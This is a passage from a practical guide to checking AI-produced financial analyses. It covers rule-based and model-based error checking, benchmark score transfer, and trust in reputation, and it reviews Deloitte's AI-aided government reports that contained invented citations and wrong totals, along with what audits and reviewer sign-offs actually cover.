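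Strong self-preference seems to be a problem with particular models rather than with AI judges in general. It also seems weaker when judgments are less subjective, since the medical benchmark study found comparatively little bias on its more verifiable criteria. If uncertainty is the main cause, giving the judge the source documents and a calculation to compare should help more than hiding the author's identity, which will achieve little.

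### Dividing the work between rules, models and evidence

Rules are dependable where a relation is exact but can't notice anything else. Language models notice much more but often can't tell an error from an omission. It therefore makes sense to let rules decide what they can, and to treat a model's findings as suspicions until a calculation or a source document confirms them:

1. A program tests every exact relation and reports one of three results: it holds, it fails, or it can't be tested because a line is missing.
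2. A language model reads the output together with the request and the notes, and lists anything suspicious. For each item it names the figures involved and the evidence that would settle the matter.
3. A program or a person obtains that evidence and either confirms the error or closes the item.

Suppose a summary of the invented company's balance sheet lists cash of 85, receivables of 65 and total assets of 370, but no other assets. The program can't test the total because it can't determine whether the list is complete. The model flags the unexplained 220 and requests the full balance sheet. If that shows equipment of 220, the reviewer closes the item. If it shows equipment of 202, the assets add up to 352, and the gap of 18 confirms an error, perhaps two swapped digits.

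The prompt in FinVerBench allowed models to answer only "error" or "no error", with no option to withhold a verdict. FinVerify, the system for checking answers against company filings, has that option. Someone then has to deal with the undecided cases, but that is better than a false alarm for every incomplete list.

A language model can also suggest new rules. The reviewer should first run each one on statements known to be correct, and drop or narrow any rule that flags an error in them. The first such test would have eliminated the rule about equipment spending. A rule that passes can then check every future set of statements with almost no extra work, and unlike the model, it will always give the same result for the same statements.

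The evidence in the third step has to come from outside the model. If the reviewer asks the same model whether it was right to flag Cisco, it may repeat its correct sum of $18.2 billion with the same apparent confidence. The reviewer could settle the question in a minute by checking the full list of current assets in Cisco's filing.

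## Relying on reputation, sign-off and audit

Most people who receive a workbook or report run few checks of their own and rely on whoever made or signed it. This is often sensible, because nobody has time to trace every figure they use. But this trust is worth something only if the source's past errors would have become known.

### When reputation is evidence

A good reputation is strong evidence when the producer has done similar work before, when someone would have noticed any errors in that work, and when errors have consequences for the producer.

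People who rely on a good reputation easily overlook whether anyone would have noticed the errors. Suppose a consultant has delivered 100 models and 20 of them contain a serious error. If clients discover only one in four of these errors, the consultant's error rate seems to be 5% instead of 20%. Someone who forecasts a hotel's occupancy for tomorrow learns of a mistake within a day, but someone who estimates the benefits of a merger over twenty years may never learn of one.

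A short record of correct work is also weak evidence of reliability. A colleague whose last ten workbooks were all correct could still make errors in 26% of workbooks, because someone with that error rate would produce ten correct workbooks in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰).

| Producer | Relevant track record | How errors come to light | What an error costs the producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | Results of the same version on similar tasks | Users check its work and keep a record | Nothing, though the vendor may lose a customer |
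| Software product | Results with the same model, tools and settings | Users report faults, mostly visible ones | Lost sales; terms of use often limit liability |
| Colleague | Earlier workbooks of the same kind | Others use the figures and ask questions | Embarrassment and time spent on repairs |
| Firm | Work by the same team on similar questions | Clients or outsiders complain | Refunds and lost contracts |

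A discovered error has to cost the producer enough to change what it does. Suppose a thorough review of a report costs a firm $20,000 and lowers the chance that a client discovers a serious error from 12% to 2%. If the firm would only have to refund $100,000, the review saves it $10,000 on average, which is less than the review costs. If the firm would also lose $500,000 in profit from future contracts, the review saves it $60,000 on average, three times its cost.

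### Why a benchmark average may not transfer

An AI agent's benchmark score is often the nearest thing it has to a reputation. But the score is an average, so it depends on the mix of tasks. For example, 80% of a benchmark's tasks might be routine and the rest unusual, while only 30% of a firm's own work is routine.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on routine tasks | 90% | 80% |
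| Pass rate on unusual tasks | 30% | 50% |
| Benchmark average | 78% | 74% |
| Expected pass rate on the firm's work | 48% | 59% |

Agent A leads the benchmark, but the firm should choose Agent B. The firm can see this only from the pass rates for each type of task, which a leaderboard may not include.

Reweighting the scores won't be enough if the firm's tasks differ in other ways, for example because its staff write vaguer instructions. A better test is to run the agent on a set of the firm's past tasks with known answers, and to repeat this whenever the model or the product around it changes. With 20 tasks the result is rough, since an agent that passes 12 could have a true pass rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%. But the test still shows which kinds of error the agent makes on the firm's work.

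### How labels change trust

Telling people that a number came from an algorithm can make them trust it too little or too much. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts, including bad ones, before they chose whether to bet on the model or on a human forecaster. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

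Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that laypeople gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm's advice less than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

The two results are compatible, because participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study lost confidence after seeing the model make mistakes. People may trust an AI system too much at first and too little after one embarrassing error. This is only a guess when applied to AI-built workbooks, because neither experiment used a chatbot or measured how long people spent checking.

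If an AI system's forecasts are off by 8% on average and a colleague's by 12%, a manager who switches to the colleague after one bad AI forecast will usually get worse forecasts. A reviewer can limit the influence of knowing who or what made an output by checking it before finding out. Afterwards, that knowledge helps the reviewer decide which errors to look for.

### Deloitte's 2025 report to the Australian government

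In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a computer system that automatically penalises job seekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte had to compare the system's code with the law and government policy. The report cost A$440,000 and is dated 4 July 2025.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report cited a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford that he had never heard of. He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media, according to *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, an Associated Press story in Castanet. On 22 August, a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of doubtful sources, which the department later released with its Deloitte correspondence.

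| In Deloitte's report | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Two books by Crawford, one of them cited on five pages | Neither book exists |
| A 2012 article by Carolyn Adams | It doesn't appear to exist |
| An article by Terry Carney, cited in support of a modular system design | The title was wrong, and the real article is about conditions on welfare |
| A summary of a Federal Court case, with words attributed to the judge | The summary contained errors and the quotation was invented |

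Deloitte explained the cause in a letter of 2 September that the Department of Finance released. Near the end of the project, its staff used generative AI to shorten the summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. They gave the AI tools the full list of sources, but some of the finished citations were still wrong. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

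Looking up each cited work in a library catalogue would have exposed the invented books. Checking 100 works at five minutes each would take just over eight hours. Deloitte had trained its staff to compare AI output with the source material, but in its apology of 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that they had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

The department had agreed to a different use of AI, a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the system's code. It complained that nobody had told it AI had caused the citation errors, although Deloitte had told the Department of Finance that the client knew the cause. Deloitte's corrected report discloses the code-analysis tool. Its letter listing the changes doesn't mention disclosing the use of AI that led to the errors in the citations and the court case.

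Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department had demanded A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price of the report.

### Citation errors and analytical errors

Deloitte maintained that the corrections didn't change its findings or recommendations. Rudge disagreed, and PQ Magazine's *AI errors ‘star’ in Deloitte report* quotes him as saying that nobody can trust recommendations built on a flawed and originally undisclosed method.

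In some places, Deloitte's corrected report replaced a single invented reference with five or more real ones. In Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*, Rudge argues that this suggests the original claims did not rest on any particular source. This is his best argument, and it seems right for those claims, because a writer who had taken a fact from a real book and garbled the title would only need to correct that title.

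The known errors are all in the citations and the court summary, so they don't show that the code analysis was wrong. That analysis used another tool and other evidence. Deloitte's assurance isn't enough to show that the analysis was right, because the firm's own chief risk officer directed the review after the complaint, and the changes it lists correct the text without repeating the analysis. To settle the question, someone independent would have to compare the code with the law again for a sample of the findings.

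The court case is hard to classify. Misquoting a judge is a citation error, but in a report on whether a system follows the law, the law is also an input to the analysis.

A second Deloitte report contained plain arithmetic errors. Western Australia paid A$166,000 for a study of merging three universities. Deloitte said in the report that it had used generative AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, describes references to sources that don't exist as well as wrong totals. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors* relays the figures from The Guardian, in millions of Australian dollars:

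| Scenario | Costs up to "day 1" | Next five years | Correct total | Total in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two universities, high cost | 514 | 145 | 659 | 399 |
| Three universities, low cost | 396 | 116 | 512 | 823 |

Anyone could have found these errors by adding two numbers. The stated totals make merging three universities look more than twice as expensive as merging two. The correct total for three is lower, though the comparison is between a low-cost scenario and a high-cost one. It isn't known whether AI produced the totals, since people also mistype numbers.

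The government said it had been told the errors don't affect the modelling. This could be true if the model uses the individual costs and someone typed the totals into the appendix by hand. A reviewer with the workbook could find out in minutes by checking which formulas refer to the totals. Even if none do, the assumptions are still open to question, and Times Higher Education's *Merger cost-benefit analysis slated as ‘nonsense’* (2026) reports that critics called them flawed too.

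The consequences were harsher this time. The state demanded a full refund and suspended Deloitte from most government work for three months, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*, which relays ABC News. Deloitte had not yet repaid the fee when the state announced the suspension.

In New Zealand, the error was in the analysis. Deloitte concluded that Wellington's council employed 330 more people than it needed, but RNZ's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026) explains that Deloitte had double-counted current employees and vacant roles. Suppose a council has 100 positions, of which 10 are vacant. Counting all 100 as employees and then adding the 10 vacancies gives 110, when only 90 people work there. Deloitte's conclusion would be wrong even if every reference in the report were correct. The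 mayor says that AI wrote large parts of the report, but he hasn't said which, and double-counting is also a common human error.

These cases don't show that Deloitte is less reliable than its rivals. Stanciuc notes that KPMG and PwC have had similar problems with AI-written reports. Governments also publish many of the reports they buy, so outsiders like Rudge can read them. A private company that commissions a report may be its only reader, so errors are less likely to become public or to damage the reputation of the firm that wrote it.

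### What a signature covers

A name on a document shows who is accountable for it, but not what that person checked. Deloitte's name was on all three reports, but in Western Australia nobody who reviewed the appendix seems to have added up the costs. A review is much better evidence if the reviewer states what it covered, what it found and who may rely on it.

Banks often ask for a model audit before they lend to a large project such as a toll road. An outside firm reviews the spreadsheet that forecasts the project's cash flow, within a scope the parties agree in advance. This differs from a financial statement audit, which covers a company's accounts for a past period.

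| | Model audit | Financial statement audit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One version of a forecasting workbook | A company's statements for a past period |
| Typical work | Inspecting formulas, testing changed inputs, comparing the model with contracts | Assessing risks, testing records and controls, examining estimates |
| Conclusion | Whether the model calculates as intended, within the agreed scope | Whether the statements as a whole are free from material misstatement |
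| Usually left out | Whether the assumptions are realistic | Small errors, forecasts and the quality of the business |

A toll-road model that forecasts twice the likely traffic can pass a model audit, as long as its formulas handle that traffic correctly. So the lender needs a separate report from a traffic expert. The audit also no longer covers any part of the workbook that someone changes afterwards.

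The Audit Office of New South Wales' *Universities 2025* (2026) describes financial audits as designed to give "reasonable assurance" that statements are true and fair. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, because auditors test samples and accept small errors. It also doesn't cover work that starts from audited figures. For example, an auditor may have approved the hotel's revenue of $2,452,800 for last year, but an AI agent could copy that number correctly into a forecast and then apply an impossible growth rate.

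Liability is usually limited as well. A model auditor's contract normally names the parties who may rely on the report and caps what they can claim. If the cap is $2 million and a lender loses $20 million because the auditor missed a formula error, the lender can recover at most a tenth of its loss from the auditor. Investors who aren't named may recover nothing. In some places, accountants' liability is also limited under the law. For example, Deloitte's letters to the Australian government carry a notice that an approved scheme limits its liability.

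An auditor can also fail to do the work that the opinion implies. Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, examined 558 internal complaints about audits at Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, and 35 raised suspected misconduct, according to The Straits Times' *Australian regulator finds more suspected audit misconduct at Big Four firms* (2026). The most common concerns were that auditors had falsified their work, documented it inaccurately or recorded it without enough evidence. The 35 cases are 6% of the complaints, not of all audits, and ASIC is still considering whether to act on them.

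Audit evidence normally stays in the auditor's files, so a reader of the opinion can't detect such problems. ASIC also found that firms had treated some complaints as workplace matters rather than questions about audit quality. Outsiders then never hear of the error, which weakens the feedback a reputation depends on.

Audits are still useful. An auditor can examine invoices and bank records that outsiders never see, and managers who expect an audit have a reason to keep better records. But someone who receives an AI-built forecast described as "based on audited figures" should ask which figures the auditor covered, and then check the steps that came after the audit.

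### What a reviewer should record

An internal reviewer can give colleagues the same kind of information as a good model audit, in much less space. The record below is for an invented review of the hotel's monthly forecast.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Monthly revenue, costs and profit for next year; not the tax sheet |
| Checks run | Read all 40 distinct formulas; traced price and occupancy to the booking system; set occupancy to 0% and 100% |
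| Exceptions | August used July's occupancy, so revenue was $11,904 too low (corrected); wages not traced because the payroll file was missing (open) |
| Version | Version 7 of the workbook, saved on 12 March, with its hash; name and version of the AI agent that built it |
| Responsible person | The finance manager, who did not build the model and can stop its release |

The reviewer should state in the scope what they left out, because readers tend to assume that a review covered the whole file. In the list of checks, "checked the formulas" is too vague, because another person couldn't repeat the check or tell whether it included hidden sheets.

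Exceptions include checks that the reviewer couldn't complete. In this example, wages of $1,200,000 are the hotel's largest cost, so the unfinished wage check matters more than the August error. Someone who read only "one error found and corrected" would think the forecast was more reliable than it is.

A first review that finds no exceptions may deserve a second look. A large workbook that nobody has reviewed before probably contains an error, so the reviewer likely missed something.

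The responsible person must understand the work and have the authority to reject it. An AI agent can fill in most of the record, ideally from an automatic log of its steps, but it can't answer to the owner for a bad decision. An entry such as "reviewed by Finance" isn't enough, because each person in the department may think a colleague did the checking.

The version reviewed matters because AI agents can change a workbook in minutes. If an agent updates the room price the day after the review, the review record covers only the old file, and the reviewer has to trace the new price and repeat the tests that depend on it.
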